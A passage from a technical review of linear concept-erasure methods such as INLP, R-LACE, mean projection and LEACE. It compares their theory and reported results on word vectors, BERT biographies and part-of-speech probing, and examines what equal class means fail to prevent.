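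Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, use a small example to prove that an invertible linear change of coordinates can change the number of rounds INLP takes. Let $S$ and $N$ be independent standard normal variables, let the label be the sign of $S$, and let the representation be $(S + aN,\, N)$. For every value of $a$, the representation contains the same information, and deleting its first coordinate removes all information about the label. Yet INLP takes one round if $a=0$ and two rounds otherwise. In simulations on large samples, it stopped after one round in all 20 runs with $a=0$, and took at least two in all 20 runs for each of five nonzero values of $a$. Jin and colleagues were responding partly to recent work on video models that counted such rounds to estimate how many dimensions a physical variable occupies.

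There are two simple repairs, and each leads to a method from the previous section. One is to whiten the data first, which makes every vector an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. A single least-squares round, followed by a return to the original coordinates, is then exactly LEACE. The other is to keep the coordinates and replace the classifier with the unit direction that has the greatest covariance with $Z$. This direction is $\delta$, and the result is mean projection. *Null It Out* discusses a similar idea. It notes that INLP resembles partial least squares, a regression method that picks directions by covariance, but considers covariance less suited to classification. That is correct, but covariance is still the better criterion for choosing what to erase.

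### The stopping rule

INLP's stopping rule is closer to the right condition than its choice of direction is. If the classifier were unpenalised logistic regression and INLP ran until training returned zero weights, it would achieve linear guardedness, even if it removed more information than necessary.

In practice, users apply the stopping rule by checking accuracy, which can fall to chance before the class means are equal. After one round on the four points, the best logistic regression has a cross-entropy of 0.587, well below the 0.693 that a constant prediction attains, yet it classifies only two of the four points correctly. A user who checked accuracy would stop there, even though the means still differ and a different threshold on the same score would classify three points correctly. With the hinge loss and unbalanced classes, even the weights can be zero before the means are equal,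 as in the degenerate support vector machines of Rifkin and colleagues.

### Gender in word vectors

The main test in *Null It Out* used 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds of INLP with support vector machines, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, so the method worked by its own standard. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, as one would expect of a linear eraser.

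The labels came from ranking words by their projection on a single direction, "he" minus "she". The theorem explains the otherwise surprising 80.7% accuracy after deleting that direction and nine similar ones. If the vectors were normally distributed, the best classifier would point exactly along "he" minus "she", and $\delta$ would point along $\Sigma_{XX}$ times that vector. Deleting the direction that defined the labels would therefore leave a difference in class means along every remaining direction correlated with it.

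Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiments with mean projection. For two classes, one projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. For three classes, mean projection requires two projections, which reduced accuracy to about 34%, while INLP took 12 rounds to reach 35%. Mean projection also disturbed the vectors less. It changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), while INLP changed 43.

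INLP did seem to have an extra benefit on SimLex-999, which tests how well similarities between word vectors agree with human judgements. The correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after INLP but hardly rose after mean projection. Ravfogel and colleagues had suggested that the removed gender component was unrelated to human judgements of similarity. If so, the later rounds of INLP might have removed subtler traces of gender that a single projection missed.

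Haghighatkhah and colleagues noticed that most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when linear classifiers already predicted gender with close to chance accuracy. They therefore replaced the later rounds with projections along random directions, sampled to favour those with high variance, and ran each variant 500 times.

| Procedure | Mean SimLex-999 correlation |
|---|---|
| No projection | 0.373 |
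| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random projections | 0.486 |
| Mean projection, then 34 random projections | 0.478 |
| 35 random projections | 0.447 |

Random projections alone produced nearly two thirds of the gain, so most of it came from reducing the number of dimensions rather than removing gender. Results were similar on a test of association between names and stereotyped words, but random projections helped there only after an initial targeted projection.

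INLP did slightly better than mean projection on one measure, the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession. When both methods erased gender from biographies encoded by BERT, this gap was 0.065 after INLP and 0.083 after mean projection, at similar accuracy. INLP used 300 classifiers, while mean projection used 28 directions, one per profession. Since the theorem does not concern this gap, deleting more directions may well reduce it further.

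### Part of speech in BERT

Unnecessary deletion matters most in *amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021 to test whether a model uses a property. The technique erases the property from the model's internal vectors and measures how much worse the model performs. If the eraser also deletes other information, a drop in performance is no longer evidence that the model uses the property.

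In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated such an experiment on BERT, erasing 18 part-of-speech labels from one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered the rank of the vectors by 360, nearly half of BERT's 768 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common label. LEACE lowered the rank by only 17. INLP also damaged word prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE damaged it most at layer 11. A researcher relying on INLP would therefore have placed BERT's use of part of speech several layers too early.

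As a control for each eraser, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues deleted as many random directions as the eraser had and compared the effect on BERT's word prediction, which was 94.1% accurate without intervention.

| Property erased | Directions, INLP | Accuracy, INLP | Accuracy, random | Directions, LEACE | Accuracy, LEACE | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
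| Fine part of speech | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random deletion, so its effect can't show whether BERT uses them. (The 779 directions cannot all be independent, as BERT has only 768 dimensions.) Erasing a property with LEACE or mean projection always did more damage than the random control. For coarse part of speech, INLP also did more damage than the control, but it indicates a loss of 21 points, compared with 4 for LEACE.

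These figures come from single runs, and the INLP figures vary with the random initialisation of its classifiers. In the original experiment by Elazar and colleagues, INLP needed fewer rounds and passed the control for fine part of speech as well.

### Damage to unrelated features

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) studies how INLP harms features a model needs for its main task. The analysis assumes conditions that ought to favour INLP. Some coordinates of the representation depend on the concept and separate its classes perfectly, and the remaining coordinates serve the main task. A support vector machine trained to predict the concept could ignore the task coordinates without losing any accuracy.

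The classifier still uses the task coordinates if they help separate the examples nearest the boundary, known as the margin points. A support vector machine maximises the distance from the boundary to these points, and a small weight on the task coordinates increases that distance. INLP then projects along a slanted direction, which mixes the two kinds of feature. In the paper's illustration, a profession classifier that did not depend on gender begins to depend on it after the first projection. Further rounds keep shortening the vectors and can eventually remove all the information in them.

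To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so that they could not learn to use it. They then froze the classifiers and applied INLP to their inputs. An ideal eraser would have left the accuracy unchanged. In a synthetic task of detecting number words, with sentence length as the concept, accuracy fell to 50% whether or not the concept was correlated with the task label. In a task of detecting contradictions between sentences, with negation words as the concept, it fell to chance only when the two were correlated. With correlation, it also fell below 60% on two Twitter datasets. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all these classifiers used the concept.

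Stopping early did not solve the problem. In the synthetic task, where task and concept labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy first dropped at about the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before the erasure.

Only part of this is specific to INLP. When the task is correlated with the concept, the class means usually differ in the task features as well, and any affine eraser that guards the concept has to remove that difference. Mean projection and LEACE do so by subtracting a multiple of $\delta$ that depends on the concept features, so they also mix the concept and task features, which would affect a frozen classifier.

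But the condition that Kumar and colleagues identify concerns only the margin points, and it can hold even when the task features have the same mean in both classes. In that case, mean projection and LEACE avoid the damage. They move points only along $\delta$, which has no component in the task features, so those features stay unchanged. The first coordinate of the four-point dataset has equal class means, and both methods preserve it, whereas INLP distorts it in the first round and deletes it in the second.

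## Adversarial erasure seen through the theorem

INLP trains a classifier, deletes its direction and trains another from scratch. In adversarial erasure, the classifier and the eraser are trained together, each adjusting to the other's latest state. The eraser can be the neural network that produces the vectors, as in gradient-reversal training, or a single projection applied to finished vectors, as in R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure).

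### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, devised gradient reversal for classifiers that have to work on data from a new source, such as real photographs when the labeled training images are synthetic. They wanted vectors that do not reveal which source the data came from. In concept erasure, the protected attribute $Z$ takes the place of the source.

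Adversarial erasure trains three networks together. An encoder turns each input into a vector $h$, a task classifier predicts the task label from $h$, and an adversary predicts $Z$ from $h$. The adversary minimises its loss $L_{\text{adv}}$, while the encoder minimises $L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight on hiding $Z$. To compute both updates in one backward pass, Ganin and Lempitsky insert a layer between the encoder and the adversary that leaves the vectors unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradients by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass.

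A linear adversary computes a score $s = b + w^{\top}h$ and assigns class 1 the probability $\sigma(s)$. The derivative of its cross-entropy with respect to $h$ is $(\sigma(s) - z)\,w$. Because the gradient reversal layer flips the sign, a training step pushes the vectors of class 1 against $w$ and those of class 0 along $w$. This lowers $w^{\top}\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means. If the adversary were retrained to its optimum after every step, its loss would reach the trivially attainable loss exactly when $\delta = 0$. Ganin and Lempitsky described a method of the same period, which brings the means of the two sources together, as a "first-order" approximation to theirs, but for a linear adversary equal means are the exact target.

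In practice the adversary takes one small step for each step of the encoder, so it may be far from its optimum. Ganin and Lempitsky treat its loss as a measure of how much the two sources differ only if the adversary is optimal for the current vectors. Otherwise, it can perform at chance however much the class means differ. On the four-point dataset, an adversary with the score $x_1$ classifies half the points correctly and has a cross-entropy of 0.813, worse than the constant predictor's 0.693, even though the score $x_2 - x_1$ separates the classes perfectly. An adversary with zero weights is no more informative, because it returns a zero gradient to the encoder whatever the class means are.

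The difference lies in a single symbol. If $\eta_t$ is the adversary at the end of training, chance-level performance means roughly that

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\eta_t(h), Z)] \ge L_\tau, \qquad\text{whereas guardedness requires}\qquad \inf_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\eta(h), Z)] \ge L_\tau.$$

### New classifiers on adversarially trained vectors

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured this difference on tweets. They trained encoders to predict either a tweet's sentiment, with labels taken from its emojis, or whether it mentioned another user. The attribute to hide was the author's race (inferred from location and wording), gender or age. Both values of each attribute were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The adversary was a neural network with one hidden layer. After training, they froze the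 encoder and trained a new network of the same design to predict the attribute from the encoder's vectors.

| Task | Attribute | New classifier, encoder trained without adversary | New classifier, encoder trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversaries were about 50% accurate. For sentiment and race, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, while the new classifier reached 56.0% on the same tweets. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new classifier reached 59.7%. Elazar and Goldberg also considered whether the encoder and adversary had overfit, removing the attributes perfectly from the training tweets but not from others. New classifiers recovered the attributes from the training tweets too, with accuracies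 between 58.1% and 64.3%, so overfitting does not explain the result.

Stronger adversaries helped unevenly. Elazar and Goldberg tried up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, larger $\lambda$, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the recovery of race from the sentiment encoder to 54.8%. With ten, the encoder could not learn its main task, and at $\lambda = 5$ sentiment accuracy fell to 50%. Using five adversaries checks the inequality for five predictors instead of one, but does not check the infimum. Elazar and Goldberg used the word "guarded" two years before *Null It Out*, for an attribute that nobody can train a classifier to predict better than chance.

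*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, qualified the finding. For mention detection, the new classifiers generalised poorly to fresh tweets and to other kinds of text, which suggests that they had picked up correlations peculiar to the sample. Such a leak is less useful to an attacker. But the adversary had trained on the same sample and missed those correlations, so its accuracy was a poor guide to what other classifiers could recover, even within that sample.

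The gap between the adversary's accuracy and that of new classifiers was far wider on BERT. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT to predict professions from short biographies while reversing the gradient from an adversary that predicted gender. The adversary's accuracy always ended below 55%, close to the 53.5% achieved by always guessing the more common gender. New classifiers then recovered gender with 99.2% accuracy if the adversary had been linear and 99.6% if it had a hidden layer, compared with 96.9% after training without an adversary.

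When a newly fitted logistic regression predicts gender this well, the class means must differ, since its optimal weights would be zero if they were equal. Subtracting one class mean from the other would therefore have revealed the failure without a new classifier. Kumar and colleagues found that adversarial removal can even do harm. Task classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept before the adversarial training were using it by the end.

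### The R-LACE game

R-LACE leaves the model alone and looks for a projection of its finished vectors. Let $\mathcal{P}_k$ be the set of orthogonal projections that remove $k$ dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues set up a game between a projection $P$ in this set and a linear predictor with weights $\theta$, and they print it as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_{n} \ell\bigl(y_n,\ \theta^{\top}Px_n\bigr).$$

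Read literally, this fixes the predictor first and chooses the projection in response, which makes the game trivial. For any $\theta$, a projection can remove the direction of $\theta$ and make every score zero. The predictor can therefore do no better than $\theta = 0$, and against $\theta = 0$ all projections are equally good, including those that do not remove the concept.

Guardedness requires the other order. One fixes the projection, then trains the best predictor on the projected vectors, and the projection should make that predictor's loss as high as possible:

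$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \min_{\theta,\,b}\ \sum_{n} \ell\bigl(y_n,\ \theta^{\top}Px_n + b\bigr).$$

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) uses this order in one of its lemmas but states the game in the opposite order. The slip does not matter if one looks for an equilibrium, a pair $(P,\theta)$ in which neither player gains by changing alone. If $P$ left the predictor some advantage over $\theta = 0$, the player choosing $P$ could remove that advantage by switching to a projection that deletes $\theta$, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

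Under the squared loss, Ravfogel and colleagues found the solution in closed form. Let the rows of $X$ be the vectors and let $y$ be the column of labels, both centred. The optimal projection removes the single direction $X^{\top}y$:

$$P = I - \frac{X^{\top}y\,y^{\top}X}{y^{\top}XX^{\top}y}.$$

After the projection, the covariance between vectors and labels is $PX^{\top}y/N = 0$, where $N$ is the number of examples. Least squares therefore returns $\theta = 0$, and the mean squared error is the variance of $y$. No projection can raise the error further, because $\theta = 0$ gives this same error under every projection.

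For two classes labelled 0 and 1 before centring, $X^{\top}y$ equals $Np(1-p)\,\delta$, where $p$ is the proportion of class 1. The solution is then mean projection. Centring matters here, as it did for SAL, because without it $X^{\top}y$ points along the mean of class 1 instead of along $\delta$.

### The closed form for logistic regression

Ravfogel and colleagues could not find a closed-form solution for logistic regression, so they used numerical optimisation. The theorem, published a year later, gives that closed form.

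For any projection, the best linear predictor does at least as well as the best constant one, so the value of the game is at most $L_\tau$. Under cross-entropy, a projection reaches $L_\tau$ if and only if the projected classes have equal means, that is, $P\delta = 0$. A projection that removes one unit direction $u$ meets this condition only if $u$ is parallel to $\delta$. For two classes with unequal means, the rank-one game therefore has exactly one solution, the projection that removes $\delta$, which is again mean projection. Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who proposed mean projection in the same year, discuss the R-LACE game as a separate approach in their related work.

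Earlier work by Haghighatkhah, Meulemans and colleagues (2021) offers a geometric way to see the result. They studied the same problem for support vector machines, with the projection chosen first. They observed that projecting the data along $w$ and then fitting a predictor is equivalent to fitting one on the original data with weights perpendicular to $w$. They proved that if the classifier's objective has a single local minimum, the projection problem has a single local maximum, so simple hill-climbing finds the best $w$. Under cross-entropy, the maximum is where $w$ is parallel to $\delta$. This is because weights can beat the constant predictor, after suitable scaling, whenever their inner product with $\delta$ is positive. To exclude all such weights, everything perpendicular to $w$ must also be perpendicular to $\delta$.

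On the four-point dataset, where $\delta = (0,2)$, the best cross-entropy still available after removing one direction is as follows.

| Direction removed | Best cross-entropy afterwards |
|---|---|
| (0, 1), parallel to $\delta$ | 0.693 |
| (−1, 1), the first direction INLP removes | 0.587 |
| (1, 0) | 0.347 |
| (1, 1) | 0 |

(The last two values are limits that the predictor approaches as its weights grow.)

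The printed game has no bias term, so the optimal direction under cross-entropy is $(2p-1)\mu + 2p(1-p)\,\delta$, where $\mu$ is the overall mean. This is parallel to $\delta$ if the classes are balanced or the vectors are centred, but not in general. If $k$ is larger than 1, any subspace that contains $\delta$ solves the game, and the other $k-1$ directions are arbitrary. With more than two classes, erasure requires $k$ to be at least the rank of $\Sigma_{XZ}$. Ravfogel and colleagues also suggest the hinge loss as an alternative, but this is risky with unbalanced classes. The hinge loss can be insensitive to a difference in means, so a projection that leaves $\delta$ in place may count as a solution.

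### The relaxation and the algorithm

Without the closed form, one has to search over projections, and $\mathcal{P}_k$ is an awkward set to search because it is not convex. The average of the projections onto the horizontal and the vertical axis, for example, halves every vector and is not a projection. R-LACE therefore enlarges $\mathcal{P}_k$ to its convex hull, known as the Fantope. It consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and sum to $d-k$. (The paper prints the sum as $k$, which is correct for the removed part, $I-P$.)

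The algorithm alternates between the two sides:

1. Take a gradient step on $\theta$ that lowers the loss.
2. Take a gradient step on $P$ that raises it.
3. Bring $P$ back into the Fantope. This means making it symmetric, computing its eigenvalues, shifting them all by the same amount and clipping them to the range from 0 to 1, with the shift chosen to give the right sum.

For word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 50,000 iterations. After every 1,000 batches, they froze $P$, trained the classifier to convergence and recorded its loss. At the end, they kept the $P$ with the highest recorded loss and rounded it to a true projection. These checks optimize the classifier against a fixed $P$, as guardedness requires, and the usual gradient-reversal training doesn't include them.

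The paper mistakenly describes the relaxed game as convex–concave, a class of games with good convergence theory. The loss is convex in $\theta$ for a fixed $P$, as the theory requires. But for a fixed $\theta$ the scores are linear in $P$, so the loss is also convex in $P$. The theory requires it to be concave in $P$, which is chosen to maximise the loss, so the convergence results the paper cites do not apply. The objective did not converge smoothly in the experiments, and selecting the best $P$ found during optimisation was a sensible precaution.

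Convexity in $P$ helps because a convex function on the Fantope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners are the true projections. This fits a run with $k=6$, in which the eigenvalues were close to 0 or 1 before any rounding. For $k=1$ and two classes, the relaxation is exact. A matrix in the Fantope reaches $L_\tau$ only if it sends $\delta$ to zero. The other $d-1$ eigenvalues must then sum to $d-1$ with none above 1, so they all equal 1, and the matrix is mean projection.

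### One direction in words, biographies and faces

The R-LACE experiments agree with the closed form, although Ravfogel and colleagues did not know it at the time. On GloVe words labeled male-biased or female-biased, removing one direction with R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to almost 50%. INLP had not reached that level after removing 20 directions. The correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell only from 0.399 to 0.392.

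For the biographies, they applied both methods to BERT's vectors, once with the pretrained model frozen and once after training it further on professions. The last column gives the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicts their profession, as a root mean square over professions.

| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT | 99.32% | 79.14% | 0.145 |
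| R-LACE, rank 1 | 52.48% | 78.86% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE, rank 100 | 52.77% | 77.28% | 0.102 |
| INLP, rank 1 | 98.98% | 79.09% | 0.137 |
| INLP, rank 100 | 53.21% | 71.94% | 0.099 |
| BERT trained on professions | 96.89% | 85.12% | 0.123 |
| The same, R-LACE, rank 1 | 54.59% | 85.09% | 0.117 |
| The same, INLP, rank 1 | 93.52% | 85.12% | 0.122 |
| Gradient reversal, linear adversary | 99.23% | 84.92% | 0.124 |

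On frozen BERT, R-LACE hid gender by removing one direction, while one round of INLP changed almost nothing. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to hide gender, and profession accuracy fell by seven points. Removing 100 directions with R-LACE lowered it by only two points. Once the removed subspace contains $\delta$, the predictor can't use what remains to lower its loss, so the game doesn't constrain the other 99 directions. INLP keeps choosing directions that help predict gender, which is correlated with profession in these data.

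The gap in the last column narrowed much less than gender accuracy fell, and on the further-trained model it hardly changed. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the link between predicting gender and this measure of fairness is not clear-cut.

They also applied R-LACE to the raw pixels of small grey photographs of faces. Removing one direction brought classifiers for glasses, smiles, beards and three other attributes to within one point of majority guessing. After they erased the glasses attribute, every face seemed to be wearing dark glasses. The closed form suggests that this happened because the projection sets the component along $\delta$ to zero in every image. People with dark glasses have darker pixels around the eyes, so $\delta$ is negative there, and a face without glasses has a strongly negative component along it. Removing that component darkens the eyes. Centring the images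 first and adding the mean back afterwards should instead give every face an average amount of glasses.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found the same contrast between R-LACE and INLP in language models. It tried to erase the signal in a model's internal vectors that indicates whether an answer is correct, and measured what was left by the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Across five models, the AUC was initially 0.77–0.94. Removing the single direction found by R-LACE lowered it to 0.48–0.51, while 32 rounds of INLP lowered it only to 0.58–0.75. The theorem explains why removing one direction can erase more than removing 32, but it does not guarantee an AUC near 0.5 because it does not cover ranking measures.

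### INLP, R-LACE and LEACE compared

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues compared all three methods on BERT's vectors for the biographies. They plotted a logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender from the edited vectors against the mean squared distance between the edited and original vectors. Only LEACE reached chance accuracy with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not.

The exact solution of the R-LACE game is mean projection, which makes a larger edit than LEACE unless $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_{XX}$. INLP's failure at rank 1 suggests that $\delta$ is not an eigenvector for the biographies, so LEACE should have some advantage there even over a perfectly converged R-LACE. Belrose and colleagues nevertheless describe R-LACE's solution as "very close to ours". Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also found that mean projection and LEACE performed similarly when erasing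 grammatical properties from BERT. Mean projection hid fine-grained part of speech slightly better, and LEACE hid coarse-grained part of speech slightly better. INLP changed the vectors far more than either, as measured by cosine similarity to the originals.

LEACE also only slightly reduced accuracy on the main task, predicting profession, from 79.3% on the original vectors to 77.3% on the erased ones. The gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158.

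The largest difference was that LEACE ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. LEACE needs only means, covariances and a few matrix operations, whereas R-LACE computes a new set of eigenvalues each time it updates the projection. Finding the orthogonal projection that R-LACE searches for takes even less computation, because it can be done by averaging each class and subtracting the averages.

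## What equal means do not prevent: accurate thresholds, ranking and nonlinear readers

Subtracting the difference in class means stops linear predictors from lowering any convex loss. But people who audit erased vectors usually measure how often a classifier is right, how well a score ranks the examples, or how much a neural network can recover. The theorem doesn't limit any of these measures, and small examples with equal class means show how high each can be.

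### Thresholds and rankings

In the skewed dataset, class 0 is at 0, nine tenths of class 1 is at $-1$ and the rest is at $+9$. Both means are 0, yet the rule "class 1 if $x < -0.5$" classifies 95% of the data correctly.

This rule's few mistakes are far from the threshold, so they add a lot to a convex loss, whereas every mistake adds the same amount to the zero-one loss. If the rare points have probability $\varepsilon$ within their class, they must lie at $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ to keep the mean at 0, and the same threshold has an accuracy of $1-\varepsilon/2$. Accuracy can therefore be arbitrarily close to 100%, but it cannot reach it, because a threshold that separates the classes perfectly also separates their means.

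Equal means do not prevent accurate ranking either. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a random example of class 1 has a higher score than a random example of class 0, with ties counted as one half. The score $-x$ puts the common points of class 1 above class 0 and the rare points below it, so its AUROC is 0.9. The distance of the rare points again has no effect, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

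A second dataset has four equally likely points at the corners of a square. Class 1 consists of $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and class 0 of $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so the label is the sign of $x_1x_2$. Both class means are at the origin. No line separates the classes, but the line $x_1+x_2=1$ separates $(1,1)$ from the other points and so classifies three of the four correctly.

| | Skewed dataset, score $-x$ | Four corners, score $x_1+x_2$ |
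|---|---|---|
| Average score, class 1 and class 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Best cross-entropy of any linear predictor | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Accuracy of the best threshold | 95% | 75% |
| AUROC | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| "Yes" decisions, class 1 and class 0 | 90% and 0% | 50% and 0% |

On the four corners, every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, although one threshold is 75% accurate. Each class is symmetric about the common mean, so reversing the sign of a score leaves its distribution in each class unchanged, and the AUROC stays the same. But reversing the sign also turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1-A$, so $A$ must be 0.5. After erasure, a linear score can rank the classes better than chance only if at least one class is not symmetric about the common mean.

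The last row of the table concerns fairness, because people make decisions by applying a threshold to the score. Suppose the two classes are groups of job applicants, and an employer interviews everyone for whom $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1. The groups have the same average score, but the employer interviews half of one group and nobody in the other.

When classes are unbalanced, accuracy can also be misleading in the other direction, making a concept look erased when the class means still differ. In the earlier hinge-loss counterexample, 90% of the examples belong to class 1 and lie at $-1$ and $+1$, while the rest lie at $0.5$. No threshold isolates the point at $0.5$, so no linear rule beats the 90% accuracy of always guessing class 1.

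More ordinary data show the same effect. If two normally distributed classes have a 90/10 split and means one within-class standard deviation apart, the best threshold is right 90.1% of the time. An auditor would hardly distinguish that from the 90% achieved by always guessing the larger class, but the AUROC is 0.76.

### Guardedness defined by accuracy

The original definition of guardedness, in *Null It Out*, nevertheless used accuracy. Haghighatkhah and colleagues kept that definition but required only that no classifier do *significantly* better than guessing the majority class. In *Log-linear Guardedness*, Ravfogel and colleagues gave a graded version of the accuracy definition alongside their definition based on V-information. Data are $\varepsilon$-guarded in terms of accuracy if the best classifier in the family beats the best constant guess by less than $\varepsilon$.

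To show that the two definitions differ, they describe a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of $\tfrac12+\Delta$. It makes no mistakes, but for a small $\Delta$ its cross-entropy is close to $\log 2$. This example does not show a difference for linear models, because V-information depends on the best model in the family, and multiplying all the classifier's weights by a large number would bring its cross-entropy close to zero. The datasets above do show that the definitions differ. The four corners have zero V-information and an accuracy gain of 25 points. The 90/10 dataset has no accuracy gain and a V-information of 0.013.

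One clear advantage of the accuracy-based definition is that it controls decisions. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if the two classes of $Z$ are equally common and the data are $\varepsilon$-guarded for accuracy, then every linear yes/no classifier, whatever its task, has a parity gap of at most $4\varepsilon$. They define this gap as the sum of the absolute differences between the classes in the rates of "yes" and of "no".

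Suppose a rule outputs "yes" for a share $a$ of class 1 and a smaller share $b$ of class 0. Used as a guess at $Z$, the rule has accuracy $\tfrac12(a + 1 - b)$, a gain of $\tfrac12(a-b)$ over chance. Its gap is $2(a-b)$, four times the gain. A rule with a large gap would therefore predict $Z$ well, even if its designer meant it for something else. On the four corners the best gain is 0.25 and the gap is 1, so the bound cannot be improved.

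$Z$ itself must be balanced, but it can be spread unevenly over the classes of the task. In the 90/10 dataset, no linear rule beats always guessing the majority class, yet the rule "$x > 0$" outputs "yes" for all of class 0 and half of class 1.

On balanced data, accuracy-based guardedness with no tolerance is a much stronger condition than equal means. If no threshold on any linear score beats 50%, every linear score must have the same distribution in both classes. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all a vector's linear scores determine the distribution of the vector, so the two classes have identical distributions and even a neural network cannot tell them apart. A projection rarely makes the distributions identical, although a formula can make the means exactly equal.

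### Outliers and the Tukey median

Outliers can keep mean projection from reducing accuracy, as on the skewed dataset, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed removing the direction that joins the Tukey medians of the two classes instead. The *Tukey depth* of a point is the smallest number of examples that lie on one side of a hyperplane through it, counting those on the hyperplane. A Tukey median is a point of greatest depth, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median.

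To compare the two methods, we add a second coordinate to the skewed dataset that is 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 0. Now $\delta = (0,1)$, and mean projection deletes the new coordinate, leaving the original skewed dataset. The Tukey medians are $(-1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Removing the direction between them puts the common points of class 1 on top of class 0, so only the rare points remain separate from class 0.

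| Direction removed | Accuracy of the best threshold | Best cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Between the means, (0, 1) | 95% | 0.693 |
| Between the Tukey medians, (−1, 1) | 55% | 0.657 |

The class means still differ after the second projection, so a linear predictor can lower the cross-entropy, but it is barely more accurate than guessing. LEACE does no better than mean projection here, because every affine map that guards the class must discard the second coordinate. Such a map either keeps the first coordinate, and with it the threshold that is 95% accurate, or sends all the data to one point.

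Using Tukey medians guarantees that, after the projection, every linear classifier makes at least as many errors as the smaller of the two medians' depths. The projection sends both medians to the same point. If a classifier's hyperplane is shifted, without turning, until it passes through that point, each class has at least as many examples on the wrong side as its median's depth, by the definition of depth. Shifting the hyperplane back can correct errors in only one class, so the errors in the other class remain. In the example, the smaller depth is nine tenths of a class, or 45% of the data, which matches the accuracy of 55%.

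The guarantee is weak for long vectors, because the median's depth may be only $n/(d+1)$ for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues show that a single projection can hardly do better. They construct datasets in which the best linear classifier makes at most $m/d$ errors (rounded up) whichever direction one removes, where $m$ is the size of the smaller class.

Exact Tukey medians are also very slow to compute in high dimensions, and fast approximations may have a depth of only about $n/d^2$. The method therefore does not appear in their experiments, and they recommend mean projection in practice.

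### What a trained probe finds

An audit can miss an accurate threshold because people seldom search for one directly. They train a probe on a convex loss and then measure its accuracy or AUROC. After exact erasure, the optimal probe under a strictly convex loss is constant on the fitting data, so all pairs are tied and the AUROC on those data is exactly 0.5, as He and colleagues observe. On the skewed dataset, logistic regression returns a slope of zero and misses the 95% rule.

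This reply to the outlier objection works well for standard classifiers, but it depends on a strictly convex loss. Under the hinge loss, which allows ties, the score $-x-0.5$ does as well on the skewed dataset as the best constant, and it is positive exactly when $x < -0.5$. A support vector machine with no penalty on its weights could therefore return the 95% rule as an optimal solution.

The reply also barely applies to a determined attacker, who can respond to suspected outliers by discarding extreme points, capping the loss or trying every threshold on each coordinate in turn. In high dimensions, finding the most accurate linear rule is computationally hard in general, which offers some protection but no guarantee. A classifier trained for a different task can also still use the erased vectors. If the people the employer wants to hire lie below $-0.5$, the employer's classifier will put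 its threshold there, and its decisions will differ between the groups.

### Softmax classifiers and later layers

A nonlinear reader can recover more than a linear one. After mean projection, a neural network with a single hidden layer still recovered gender from GloVe vectors with 81.6% accuracy, only slightly less than after INLP. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also looked at the 100 nearest neighbours of each profession word. The extent to which these neighbours shared the profession's original gender bias fell from 85.2% to 74.5% after mean projection, so words with similar bias remained largely together.

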